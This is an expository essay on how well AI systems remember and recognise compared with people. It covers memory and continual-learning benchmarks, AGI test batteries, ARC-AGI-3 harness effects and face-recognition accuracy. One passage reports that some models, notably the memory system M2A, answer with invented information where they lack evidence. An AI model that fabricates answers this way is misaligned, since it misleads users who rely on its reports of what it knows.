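Several of the tested models compressed text, doing much better on predictable streams than on random ones, but they hardly compressed video. On clips of 64 frames, most did no better than chance, and only one scored more than ten points higher when the clips were predictable. On real films of kitchens and football matches, many models did slightly worse on the more predictable clips. People presumably rely heavily on this kind of compression to remember long stretches of ordinary life, since much of it, such as the journey to work, is repetitive.

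Calibration was poor for both text and video. No model declined to answer much more often when the penalty for a wrong answer rose, and some declined less often. Many scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. The questions they declined were mostly ones they would have got wrong, which suggests that they had some information about their own uncertainty but barely used it. The main tests excluded models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic because outsiders can't count the calculations those models perform. A smaller test of such models, on even more predictable streams, gave broadly similar results.

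In other settings, some leading models reliably decline to answer when they lack evidence. When MemLens removed the evidence for a question, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined at least 94% of the time, even in conversations of 128,000 tokens. Many openly available models declined less often as the conversation grew. GLM-4.6V, for example, fell from 93% to 30%. Extra training for memory tasks also seems to make models worse at this. One memory system, M2A, declined only 23% of the time, while the model it was built on declined 82% of the time. Ren and colleagues suspect that M2A's training rewarded correct answers but never justified refusals. For someone in Ines's position, a system that invents an owner for an unfamiliar dog may be worse than one that says it doesn't know.

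### Learning from experience

A system that stores everything it has seen may still not get better at its job. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested whether systems improve with experience in six kinds of work. In one, a system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names. Prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The system scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so remembering these oddities helps. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong.

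A strong model could score well here without learning anything, so Asawa and colleagues also ran each system without any memory of earlier questions. They measured the gain from experience as a share of the possible improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{with}} - r_{\text{without}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{with}}$ and $r_{\text{without}}$ are the average scores with and without memory, and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible score. If $r_{\text{max}}$ is 1, a system that scores 0.40 without memory and 0.55 with it gains 0.15 out of a possible 0.60, or 25%.

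Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 25.4%, with the whole history in its context window, and gained 18.2% when it kept written notes instead. A more elaborate system called ACE, which maintains a "playbook" of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes after feedback had shown them to be wrong, or relied too heavily on the latest few cases. No system learned much on a task about combining medical studies.

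Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory software. This held for most of the systems, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2% and the full history 20.1%. The test also favours the full history because each task has fewer than a hundred cases, and a person handles many more over a working life. No people did the tasks, so it is unclear whether 25% is far below what a new employee would manage.

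### Continual-ARC

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) measures notes and changes to the weights on the same scale. It uses puzzles from Chollet's ARC collection, each with a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so a model can't get far by having read about the subject.

In one experiment, a system works through 200 puzzles in a row, based on 25 rules. Each rule comes up a few times, disappears for about 30 puzzles, and then returns with a new grid. Because the grid is new, the system can't reuse a stored answer, but it can solve the puzzle at once if it remembers the rule. The system gets a label that shows which rule applies.

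For each puzzle, the system has a feedback budget of 16 units. It can ask for up to eight demonstrations of the rule and make up to eight wrong attempts, each of which uses one unit. A system that remembers the rule uses no units, while one that solves the puzzle after two demonstrations and one wrong attempt uses three, or 19% of the budget. A system that fails uses all 16.

The reset control shows how much of the result comes from learning. The same system plays the same puzzles again, but the researchers wipe its memory before each one. The share saved is

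$$S = \frac{U_0 - U}{U_0}$$

where $U$ is the average share of the budget that the system uses and $U_0$ is the same figure with resets. If it uses 40% with resets and 30% without, it saves a quarter.

After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the system and give it two final tests of 100 new puzzles each. One uses the 25 familiar rules, so a system can do well by remembering them. The other uses new rules, so the system can do better than its reset version only if experience has made it better at working out rules in general.

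Lenton and colleagues tried four ways of keeping what a system had learned:

- Cached demonstrations: a program saves every demonstration the system pays for and shows it again, free of charge, when the rule returns.
- Stored programs: the model writes a short computer program for each rule. If the program reproduces the demonstrations, the software saves it and runs it next time.
- Written notes: a harness lets the model decide what to write down after each puzzle.
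- Weight updates: between puzzles, the researchers train a small set of added weights, so that the model imitates what a stronger model would do in the same situation.

Most runs used two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.3 Flash. The table gives the share of the cost each method saved in the final tests.

| Method | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, new rules |
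| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cached demonstrations | 37% | −1% | 44% | −2% |
| Stored programs | 65% | 3% | 81% | 5% |
| Notes, standard harness | −1% | −1% | 25% | 0% |
| Notes, with expert instructions | 3% | about 0% | 74% | 7% |
| Weight updates | 57% | 29% | not tested | not tested |

On new rules, only the weight updates produced clear savings. The other methods saved 3%, 5% and 7%, which could be due to chance. Stored programs worked best on familiar rules, but a program for one rule doesn't help with another.

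GLM wrote down the rule for every puzzle type, but the standard notes failed because the harness showed it only six at a time and chose them before the next puzzle was known. GLM saw the right note on only 40 of 154 occasions. The expert instructions were to write a program for each rule, check it, save it and reuse it. With these instructions, GLM's notes did almost as well as the stored programs.

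A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, showed the same pattern in three harnesses. With each harness's standard instructions, there were no measurable savings. In one harness, notes carried over only if the model marked them as global, which it never did. With the expert instructions, savings on familiar rules rose to between 62% and 72%, but the notes still did not measurably help with new rules. GPT-6 Luna is not OpenAI's flagship, so a stronger model might write more useful notes.

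Part of the 29% came from learning to use the harness. The untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles inside the harness and 31 without it. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it must also have learned something about the puzzles. The training relied on a stronger model that had the expert instructions, and two methods of updating the weights without such a teacher failed. Notes had a similar advantage in one run, in which GLM wrote notes for Qwen and both had the instructions. Those notes saved 34% on familiar rules and nothing measurable on new ones, so access to a teacher does not by itself explain the difference between training and notes.

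Training on puzzles from two users at once, with 50 rules in total, raised the saving on new rules to 40%, while training on puzzles from four users gave 39%. More varied experience seems to help up to a point, which fits the theory that slow changes to shared weights capture what many cases have in common.

### Can notes and a long context window replace learning?

Some researchers think that a large enough context window, with good notes on everything that doesn't fit, would give an AI system human-like memory. Others think that a system whose weights never change will always lack something important.

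Evidence strongly supports using notes and context windows to hold information. Models that had the text in context beat people on all ten of Wang and colleagues' tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 95.1% of questions about a user's friends, pets and belongings when it had the whole history. In Continual Learning Bench, keeping the history gave the largest gain. Continual-ARC's expert instructions also show that some failures come from what a model writes down and when the harness shows it those notes, and developers can fix both without changing the weights. People also rely on diaries and address books, and we don't conclude from this that they have poor memories.

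Critics can object, first, that AI systems can take in only a limited amount at once. In Nguyen and colleagues' test, 172 events filled about 325,000 tokens, or about 1,900 tokens each. At ten such events a day, the eight months between Ines's two meetings with Otto would fill about 4.5 million tokens. Pictures reach the limits even sooner. According to Berman and Deng, Google's service accepted at most 3,600 images per request, OpenAI's 1,500 and Anthropic's 600, so none of them could take Standing's 10,000 photographs at once. Accuracy also falls as a conversation grows, though Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by only two percentage points in MemLens.

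Notes avoid the problem of size, but Han and colleagues argue that neither a search tool nor a long context window is yet a reliable long-term memory. For that, they say, a system must also choose what to store, update outdated facts, resolve conflicts and delete things. MemEye's outdated pictures and the unmarked notes in Continual-ARC are examples of failures at these tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues gave the models of 2025 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

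The critics' best evidence is the test on new rules, where weight updates saved 29% and notes saved almost nothing. A person who has solved 200 puzzles usually gets better at puzzles, even if they can't say what they learned, and such skill may be hard to write down. The puzzles' rules share many building blocks, so useful general notes were possible, but no system wrote notes that helped.

For holding information, I find the case for notes and context windows more convincing. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a machine needs to change its weights to recognise Otto, provided it kept a picture of him and its search can find it. For learning, the evidence favours changing the weights, but it comes from one benchmark, one small model and a method that needed a teacher. This evidence would be undermined if a strong model wrote good general advice for itself and then did better on new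 rules. Developers are also working on ways to change the weights. Google Research's *The sleep framework* proposes a way for language models to retain knowledge during continual learning.

### Human abilities without a matched test

MemLens, MemEye, Continual Learning Bench and Continual-ARC have no human scores, so they can't show how far a machine's memory is from an ordinary person's. Wang and colleagues did test people, but only in a single session of at most an hour.

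None of the experiments shows people and current general-purpose models the same thousands of pictures once each, then tests both days later with the pictures gone from the context window. The 2022 comparison came closest, but its networks were older and stored the pictures only in their weights. *A Computational Model of Continuous Recognition Memory for Natural Images* (2026) predicts when people will recognise a repeated picture. It measures familiarity by the distance to the most similar picture in memory, and works best when it compares meaning instead of simple appearance. It is meant to explain people's answers and doesn't test what an AI system remembers.

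These experiments do not even partly cover other human abilities, such as recognising thousands of faces learned over many years or remembering a new word a month after hearing it in passing. They also do not test whether a machine has a bare sense of familiarity.

All the tests of AI systems use a question to signal that there is something to remember. Nobody asked Ines whether she knew the dog; she noticed him while shopping for something else and remembered him without trying. A matched test would show a system thousands of ordinary scenes without asking about dogs, and count how often it pointed out Otto unprompted and how often it wrongly claimed to know a stranger's terrier.

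## Test batteries for the whole range of human abilities

Memory is only one of the abilities Ines used in the shop. Psychologists measure a wider range with a battery, a set of short tests that gives a score for each of several abilities. Since 2025, researchers have proposed similar batteries for AI systems to measure how close a system is to human-level generality.

### Ten abilities worth 10% each

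In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues count a system as AGI if it matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which is based on about a century of factor analysis. Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people do well. If people who can define many words also tend to understand difficult texts, for instance, vocabulary and reading tests probably draw on the same broad ability. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests for individuals now follow the theory at least loosely.

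The table gives the points that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) earned for each ability, out of ten.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
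| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Name a person introduced two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
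| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These scores date from October 2025, and newer models would probably do better on several rows. For example, GPT-5 got no points for finding paths and objects in complicated pictures, but GPT-6 Astra has since solved most of the line-tracing questions in HumanSightBench.

Classification counts for very little in the battery. Image recognition is one of five perception tasks, each worth two points, so a classifier that recognised everyday objects as well as the battery requires would have an AGI score of 2%.

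Ines would not score 100% either. The mathematics items go up to multivariate calculus, and one of the visual items asks for a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues acknowledge that scoring 100% means mastering every area tested, which is far more than a college degree implies. The total therefore doesn't measure how far a model is from an ordinary person. The individual rows are more useful for that, especially memory storage, where most people would do well and both models scored zero.

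### What the memory items ask

The battery gives four points for associative memory, three for meaningful memory and three for verbatim memory.

- **Associative:** The system sees several faces, each with a full name. After 48 hours' worth of other experiences, it sees a face and must give the name, or say that it has not seen the face before. Other items test whether it still follows a user's preferences a week later without a reminder, or can still carry out a procedure that someone taught it.
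- **Meaningful:** The system reads a 3,000-word story or watches a film, and later explains the plot and what the characters wanted. It must also remember what it discussed with a user a week ago, and in what order.
- **Verbatim:** The system reproduces a phone number, a limerick or a circuit diagram. After seeing a set of 10–20 words, it must recall at least 90% of them, and at least 90% of the words it gives must be right.

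The item with faces is quite close to what Ines did, although someone introduces the faces and later asks about them.

Every item must be run in a new session, with external tools such as internet search turned off. These rules largely explain the zeros. A model on its own cannot keep a name from one session to the next, so it would fail whether the test used one face or a thousand. The zeros therefore reflect how these models work and don't measure how much they could remember with an external memory.

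The rule's only example of an external tool is internet search, so it is unclear whether notes that an assistant saves for itself also count. But Hendrycks, Song and colleagues are suspicious of such aids, which they call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to hide a weakness. A long context window can hide the lack of lasting memory, because a user can paste in everything the system should have remembered. Search can hide both the model's unreliable recall of what it learned in training and its lack of a growing store of private experiences. In their view, these aids use a lot of computation and break down when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be a small set of added weights that keeps changing with experience.

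They are right about the context window, since months of ordinary experience would overfill it. Their case against external memory is weaker. VisualMem answered most questions about pets correctly from stored pictures and notes, so someone who wants to know whether a machine can recognise a dog next year has no reason to give such a system a zero. Whether the memory is external matters more to someone who wants to know whether experience makes a machine better at new problems, because notes barely helped with that in Continual-ARC.

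### How to average a profile

A single total score can hide a complete failure in one ability. *A Definition of AGI* gives the example of a system that scores 90% overall but cannot store any memories, and recommends reporting the whole profile of scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead proposes averaging the scores differently.

Suppose a system scores 0.9 on one ability and 0.1 on another. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 0.5. The geometric mean multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, which gives 0.3. The harmonic mean punishes the weak score even more and gives 0.18. All three are cases of one formula:

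$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$, $n$ is the number of abilities, and $p$ sets how much a strength can make up for a weakness. Setting $p$ = 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and setting $p$ = −1 gives the harmonic mean. As $p$ approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean.

GPT-5's arithmetic mean is 57%, but its geometric mean is zero because its score for memory storage is zero. Fourati averages the generalized mean $M_p$ over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1 and calls the result a coherence-based score. This score is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

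To keep the formula from breaking down, Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth, which is why his table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. That figure is arbitrary, since one billionth would have given about 8%. The 24% depends less on the replacement and would be about 22% without it.

The best average depends on how much the abilities rely on each other. Fourati argues that people's abilities are interdependent, so a severe weakness usually impairs the whole person. This is often true, but the amnesia patient HM, whose general intelligence seemed intact, is an exception. A geometric mean would have scored him close to zero, which seems too low for someone who could still reason and hold a conversation. An arithmetic mean would have lowered his score by at most ten points, which seems too little for someone who could not live independently.

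The stricter averages are also very sensitive to how the tester treats a weak ability. If GPT-5's score for memory storage rose from 0 to 30%, its arithmetic mean would rise from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to 54%. Passing the meaningful items, which are worth three points, would be enough to produce this change. A tester might also produce it without any change to the model by counting saved notes as part of the system.

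Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of difficult puzzles, and Fourati also points out that 24% is closer to these scores than the arithmetic mean is. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. Slightly harder puzzles would have lowered the scores and changed the match.

### Comparing a system with a sample of people

Google DeepMind's framework puts more emphasis on testing people. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier batteries leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition,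 combine several of the others.

Some of the more specific abilities that Burnell and colleagues list match the scene in the hardware shop better than anything in the 2025 battery. Their attention category, for example, includes noticing something new or unexpected, which Ines had to do before she could recognise Otto. Their memory category includes remembering to do something at the right time, such as buying milk on reaching the shop, and discarding outdated information. They judge memory by how much a system can remember, for how long and how accurately, whatever mechanism it uses, so a file of notes could count.

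They propose a test in three stages:

1. Researchers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks stay private, so that no developer can train on them, and independent experts check them. They vary in difficulty and format.
2. A large sample of adults does the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The sample represents the population demographically, but includes only people who have finished secondary school or the equivalent.
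3. For each faculty, the researchers work out what share of the people the system outperforms. A system that beats 620 out of 1,000 people at memory, for instance, is at the 62nd percentile for memory.

The AGI score provides no natural way to compare a point for mathematics with a point for hearing. Percentiles solve this problem because the 62nd percentile means the same thing for every faculty.

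Scoring above the median in all ten faculties is an unusual standard for ordinary ability. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in 1,000 would meet it (1/2¹⁰). They are related, so more people would, but many capable adults are below the median in something. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the median in any faculty has significant weaknesses and would probably struggle in some real situations, but the same is true of most people. A fairer test of ordinary generality would compare the system's weakest faculty with each person's weakest faculty.

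The paper's profiles are hypothetical, so the framework is a plan for measuring generality, not evidence about any system. Its authors found large gaps in existing tests, particularly for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and were working with academic researchers on private tests to fill them.

Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing whole systems, including any built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work inside, and the parts may be impossible to separate. A model tested alone may also behave differently from the product that people use. The researchers admit that, under this approach, a better harness makes the same model look more intelligent. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures the system's memory. They suggest deciding case by case which tools to allow, and giving human test-takers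 the same ones.

### Games without instructions

The test ARC-AGI-3 shows how much this choice can matter. It covers far less than a battery, but it tests the ability to learn to handle something new, which should help with almost everything. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes the test as a set of simple games. Chollet co-founded the foundation, and the scoring follows his view of intelligence as efficient learning.

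The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, click on a square or sometimes undo a move. Nobody tells the player what the shapes are, what the keys do, or how to win. Suppose one key moves a blue square, and a gap in a wall opens whenever the square touches a yellow bar. The player has to discover this by trying things, guess that the goal lies beyond the wall, and plan a route. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, such as green for "go", so that general knowledge helps as little as possible.

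The designers tested each game on ten members of the public who had never seen it before, and kept it only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that humans can solve all the games therefore means that some people can solve each one. A typical person does much less well. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones.

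A system gets more credit for a level if it needs fewer actions:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here $a$ is the number of actions the system took, and $h$ is the number taken by the median person among those who completed the level. If $h$ is 10 and the system needed 20 actions, it scores 25%. If it needed 100, it scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the last counts five times as much as the first. The comparison somewhat favors humans, because people who never completed a level don't affect $h$.

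In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led on the private games with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4%, GPT-5.4 with 0.2% and Grok 4.20 with 0.1%. The testers stopped a system once it had used five times as many actions as people typically needed. Even with squaring, which makes slow progress look worse, a level completed at that limit would have earned about 4%, so the models must have failed nearly all the heavily weighted levels. Slightly newer models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

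Scores then rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a harness that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and 100% with the same two types of harness, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard harness.

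These results count against the claim in *ARC Prize 2025* (January 2026) that the reasoning of leading models is fundamentally limited by what their training covered. The models learned unfamiliar games with almost no help from general knowledge. However, developers may have trained them on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3, while solving an older ARC puzzle, used the correct numbers for the puzzle's colours without being told the code, so it had probably seen such puzzles in training. To make such training less useful, the designers kept most of the new games private and gave those different rules from the public ones.

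### Why one model got two scores

GPT-6 Astra had the same weights in both harnesses, so the 37-point difference came from what the software kept for it between moves.

According to OpenAI, the standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every action. The model can see its past moves and any notes it put in its replies, but not the thinking behind them. When the conversation passes 175,000 characters, the harness also drops the oldest messages. Suppose Ines plays one of these games and forgets her thoughts after every move, except for what she wrote on a card. If she works out that a key rotates a bridge and that two more turns will line it up, but writes down only "rotate bridge", she has to work out the rest again.

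The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, preserves the reasoning and summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. In OpenAI's July tests on the public games, these two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to a sixth. OpenAI sells access to these settings, so it had an interest in the result, but ARC Prize then found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra on its private games.

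ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, more thinking generally helped, presumably because the model had to work things out again at each move. When it could build on its earlier work, the amount of thinking hardly mattered. The top row is puzzling. If a model with no reasoning effort has no private reasoning to keep, the rise from 35.2% to 96.7% must come mostly from how the harness handled the history. The top row may lead the row for low effort because a model that doesn't reason privately can do its thinking in the visible reply,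 which the standard harness keeps.

GPT-6 Astra was good at taking notes. It invented a compact code in which "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the player's position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. But its notes left out things it needed later. The standard harness therefore tests whether a model can choose what to write down as well as whether it can learn a game. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with such notes alone, and now reports both scores.

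In March, ARC Prize decided not to use special harnesses for its official scores, because such scores can reflect the researchers' cleverness as much as the model's. One harness, which researchers had built for particular games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The Provider Adapter avoids this problem because it contains no advice about the games.

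No harness is completely neutral, either. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that the harness controls what the model remembers, which tools it has and how often it runs, and that the rules of ARC-AGI-3 specify none of this. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparison with people, because the human players kept their thoughts from one move to the next. But the human players had no tools. In a third harness, GPT-6 Astra could write programs, and it built a maze solver, rules for combat and a model of moving guards for a single game. ARC Prize rightly treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

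With its reasoning kept and its effort set to maximum, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 private games, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt. Similar or better efficiency also doesn't show that the model learned the games the way people do. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) notes that even matching sequences of moves would not prove that a person and a model had formed the same ideas.

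These scores are very little evidence of lasting memory, because the model has to keep its reasoning only until the end of a game. A person with amnesia who could remember a single game while playing it might do well on ARC-AGI-3 and would still not know Otto. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that the model "saturates" the test, but ARC Prize does not consider the model AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that no test of AGI is generally accepted, and that nobody had directly evaluated the model on several of the abilities researchers have proposed.

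### Do tests made for people work on machines?

Psychologists can learn a lot about a person from a short test because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who remembers ten names after two days will probably also remember faces and stories fairly well. Language models' abilities are far more uneven. They easily beat people at repeating lists of digits but forget the whole conversation when a new session starts. Critics therefore object that a battery based on the structure of human abilities may not measure anything coherent in a machine.

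Krakauer examined whether the structure of models' abilities stays the same over time. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a single factor explained 92% of the differences between models released from March 2023 to March 2024. Among models released from September 2024 onwards, after the arrival of models trained to reason at length, it explained 64%. The later models seemed to differ both in how well they reasoned and in how much they knew.

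This evidence is suggestive but weak, because the later group contains only four models. Random scores for so few models could produce a largest factor of about the same size, and Krakauer himself says the data cannot confirm a second factor.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) discusses a larger study that is more troubling for the AGI score. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and 12 tests. They found a strong general factor, as in people, but the four narrower groups of abilities below it made no clear sense. The AGI score's division of intelligence into ten parts relies on this middle level of the human theory.

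Reynolds also describes a 2026 study in which researchers gave language models psychological tests made for people. The models' ranking on the tests did not match their ranking by behaviour on related tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions. This is a good reason to distrust questionnaires about a model's attitudes. It is less clear that the same problem affects a test of memory, where the system has to produce the right name and cannot just describe itself favourably.

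Reynolds's own, more general argument is that any set of test results fits many explanations, which predict the same results on the test but different results elsewhere. Suppose a system names every face correctly after 48 hours. It may be able to remember people, or it may remember only people whom someone introduces by name in a clear photograph. Both explanations fit the score, but only the first kind of system would help Ines with a dog she met in passing. Adding items on law, music and geometry would broaden the battery but wouldn't show which explanation is right. To find out, a tester would have to remove the introduction or blur the photograph and see whether the system still succeeded.

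A system can also have a stable total score without being reliable on individual questions. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to test questions. Scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven percentage points on average, but gains and losses cancelled out, so the average score typically moved by less than one point.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues agree that reasoning tests, which predict a great deal about people, may not predict much about machines, and say this is why they gave every ability the same weight. They also define their items as tasks, such as remembering a story, so that testers can use new questions if a system has trained on the old ones. Burnell and colleagues expect some human faculties not to matter for machines, and they ask only what a system can do, not whether it does it as a brain would. On this reasonable view, a battery is a checklist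 of things people can do, and a system's failure on one item is informative even if scores on different items aren't correlated across machines.

This reply works well for failures but less well for successes. If a system can't name anyone it met two days ago under the conditions in which people will use it, it lacks something ordinary people have, whatever the structure of its other abilities. When a person passes the item with faces, we can assume a good deal about what else they remember, because we know how memory works in other people. With a machine, a tester would have to check separately whether it can remember a face without a name, a dog instead of a person, or someone it met eight months ago instead of two days ago.

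## Recognition and memory in systems people use

A tester chooses the questions in a battery in advance, but a police face search or a driverless car on a freeway must handle inputs that nobody selected. Four kinds of system in daily use therefore provide evidence that test batteries don't: face recognition, medical image classifiers, driverless cars, and assistants with memory.

### Matching faces

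A face recognition program finds the face in a photograph and turns it into a list of numbers called a template. It compares two templates and gives a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold set by the system's owner, the program reports that the photographs show the same person. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US standards agency NIST, Grother (2026) separates two uses. Verification compares, for example, a traveller with the photograph in a passport. Search compares one photograph with a whole gallery, which may hold 12 million people.

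Such a program differs from a plain classifier because its list of people isn't fixed. The owner can add someone with one photograph, without retraining the program. The gallery is in effect an external memory for faces, and it can hold thousands of times more than the roughly 5,000 faces an average person knows.

NIST has tested these programs for years, and they have improved. Grother, Ngan and Watson report in *State of the Art in Biometrics* that one developer's program missed 31% of the people it should have found in 2018, and its successor missed under 0.3% in 2023. Both searched a gallery of 1.6 million, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

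Miss rates depend heavily on the type of photograph. The table gives the lowest miss rate any program achieved in NIST's results of March 2023, as listed in Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*. Neurotechnology sells such programs, but most of these figures are for its competitors' programs. In every row, the gallery held 1.6 million photographs, and at most 0.3% of searches for people outside it could produce a false match.

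| Photographs compared | Lowest miss rate |
| --- | --- |
| Two police mugshots | 0.10% |
| Visa photograph and border camera | 0.16% |
| Mugshot and cheap webcam | 0.65% |
| Two border photographs at least ten years apart | 1.23% |
| Visa photograph and unattended kiosk | 4.77% |
| Mugshot and side view | 5.89% |

At the kiosks, people were looking down at a screen, and the camera often cut off part of the face.

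Newer results are similar or better. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that in July 2024 a program from NEC had a miss rate of 0.15% with false alarms limited to 0.1%. Even ordinary programs are now good at verification. Biometric Update reports that in March 2026 a program that ranked 112th at best among more than 350 missed 1.08% of genuine pairs at a threshold that accepted one false pair in a million.

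A threshold that allows one false match per million comparisons would produce about 12 false matches in a search through 12 million strangers. Search systems therefore need stricter thresholds, which make them miss more true matches.

Grother says that a leading program finds the right person every time, but only if that person is in the gallery, the stored photograph is fairly recent, and the new photograph is reasonably clear and has not been manipulated. Children are hard to recognize because their faces change. One program from 2024 missed 15.5% of girls and 22.3% of boys when the gallery photograph showed them as young teenagers and the new one was taken ten years later. Bad photographs can also cause false matches. A face only 32 pixels by 24 may get a high score against a stranger's, much as a classifier may label a paint tin as a dog with high confidence. Liguori (2026) adds in *Benchmarking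 and Evaluation*, a summary of Grother's talk, that error rates range from about 1 in 16,000 for some groups of people to 1 in 72 for others.

### Programs against examiners

*Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018) is the best-known comparison with people. The researchers asked several groups to rate whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The groups included examiners who write reports for courts, people with a natural gift for recognising faces ("super-recognisers"), and students. The researchers scored each participant by the chance that a random matching pair got a higher rating than a random non-matching pair. This measure is called AUC, and guessing gives 0.5.

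The median examiner scored 0.93 and the median student 0.68. Of the four programs tested, the one from 2015 did about as well as the median student, and the best one from 2017 scored 0.96. The test used only 20 pairs, chosen to be difficult, and scores varied widely within each group of people, with some people in nearly every group getting a perfect score. Developers have had nine more years to improve the programs, so few people today could expect to beat the leading ones at matching strangers.

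Combining one examiner's ratings with the best program's gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings, as one would expect if the examiner and the program made mistakes on different pairs. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018), a plain account by some of the researchers, recommends combining people and programs for that reason.

Grother thinks people may still be better with faces they know well, and with twins. They may also be better at ruling out a match, for instance by spotting a small mark that appears in only one of the photographs.

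### A match and a wrongful arrest

A police search often has no threshold, so the program returns a fixed number of faces, say the eight most similar, whatever their scores. If the culprit isn't in the gallery, all eight are wrong, so Grother puts the program's false alarm rate in that case at 100%. The result then depends on the person who reviews the list. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, students were right on 46% of such lists, forensic examiners on 69% and super-recognisers on 76%.

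In 2019, New Jersey police arrested Nijeer Parks after a false match. Grother's talk includes a rerun of the search, using the suspect's photograph and a gallery of 12 million people that included Parks. Fifteen of 16 programs ranked Parks first, ten of them with a high score. Checking the match with another program would therefore probably have confirmed the mistake.

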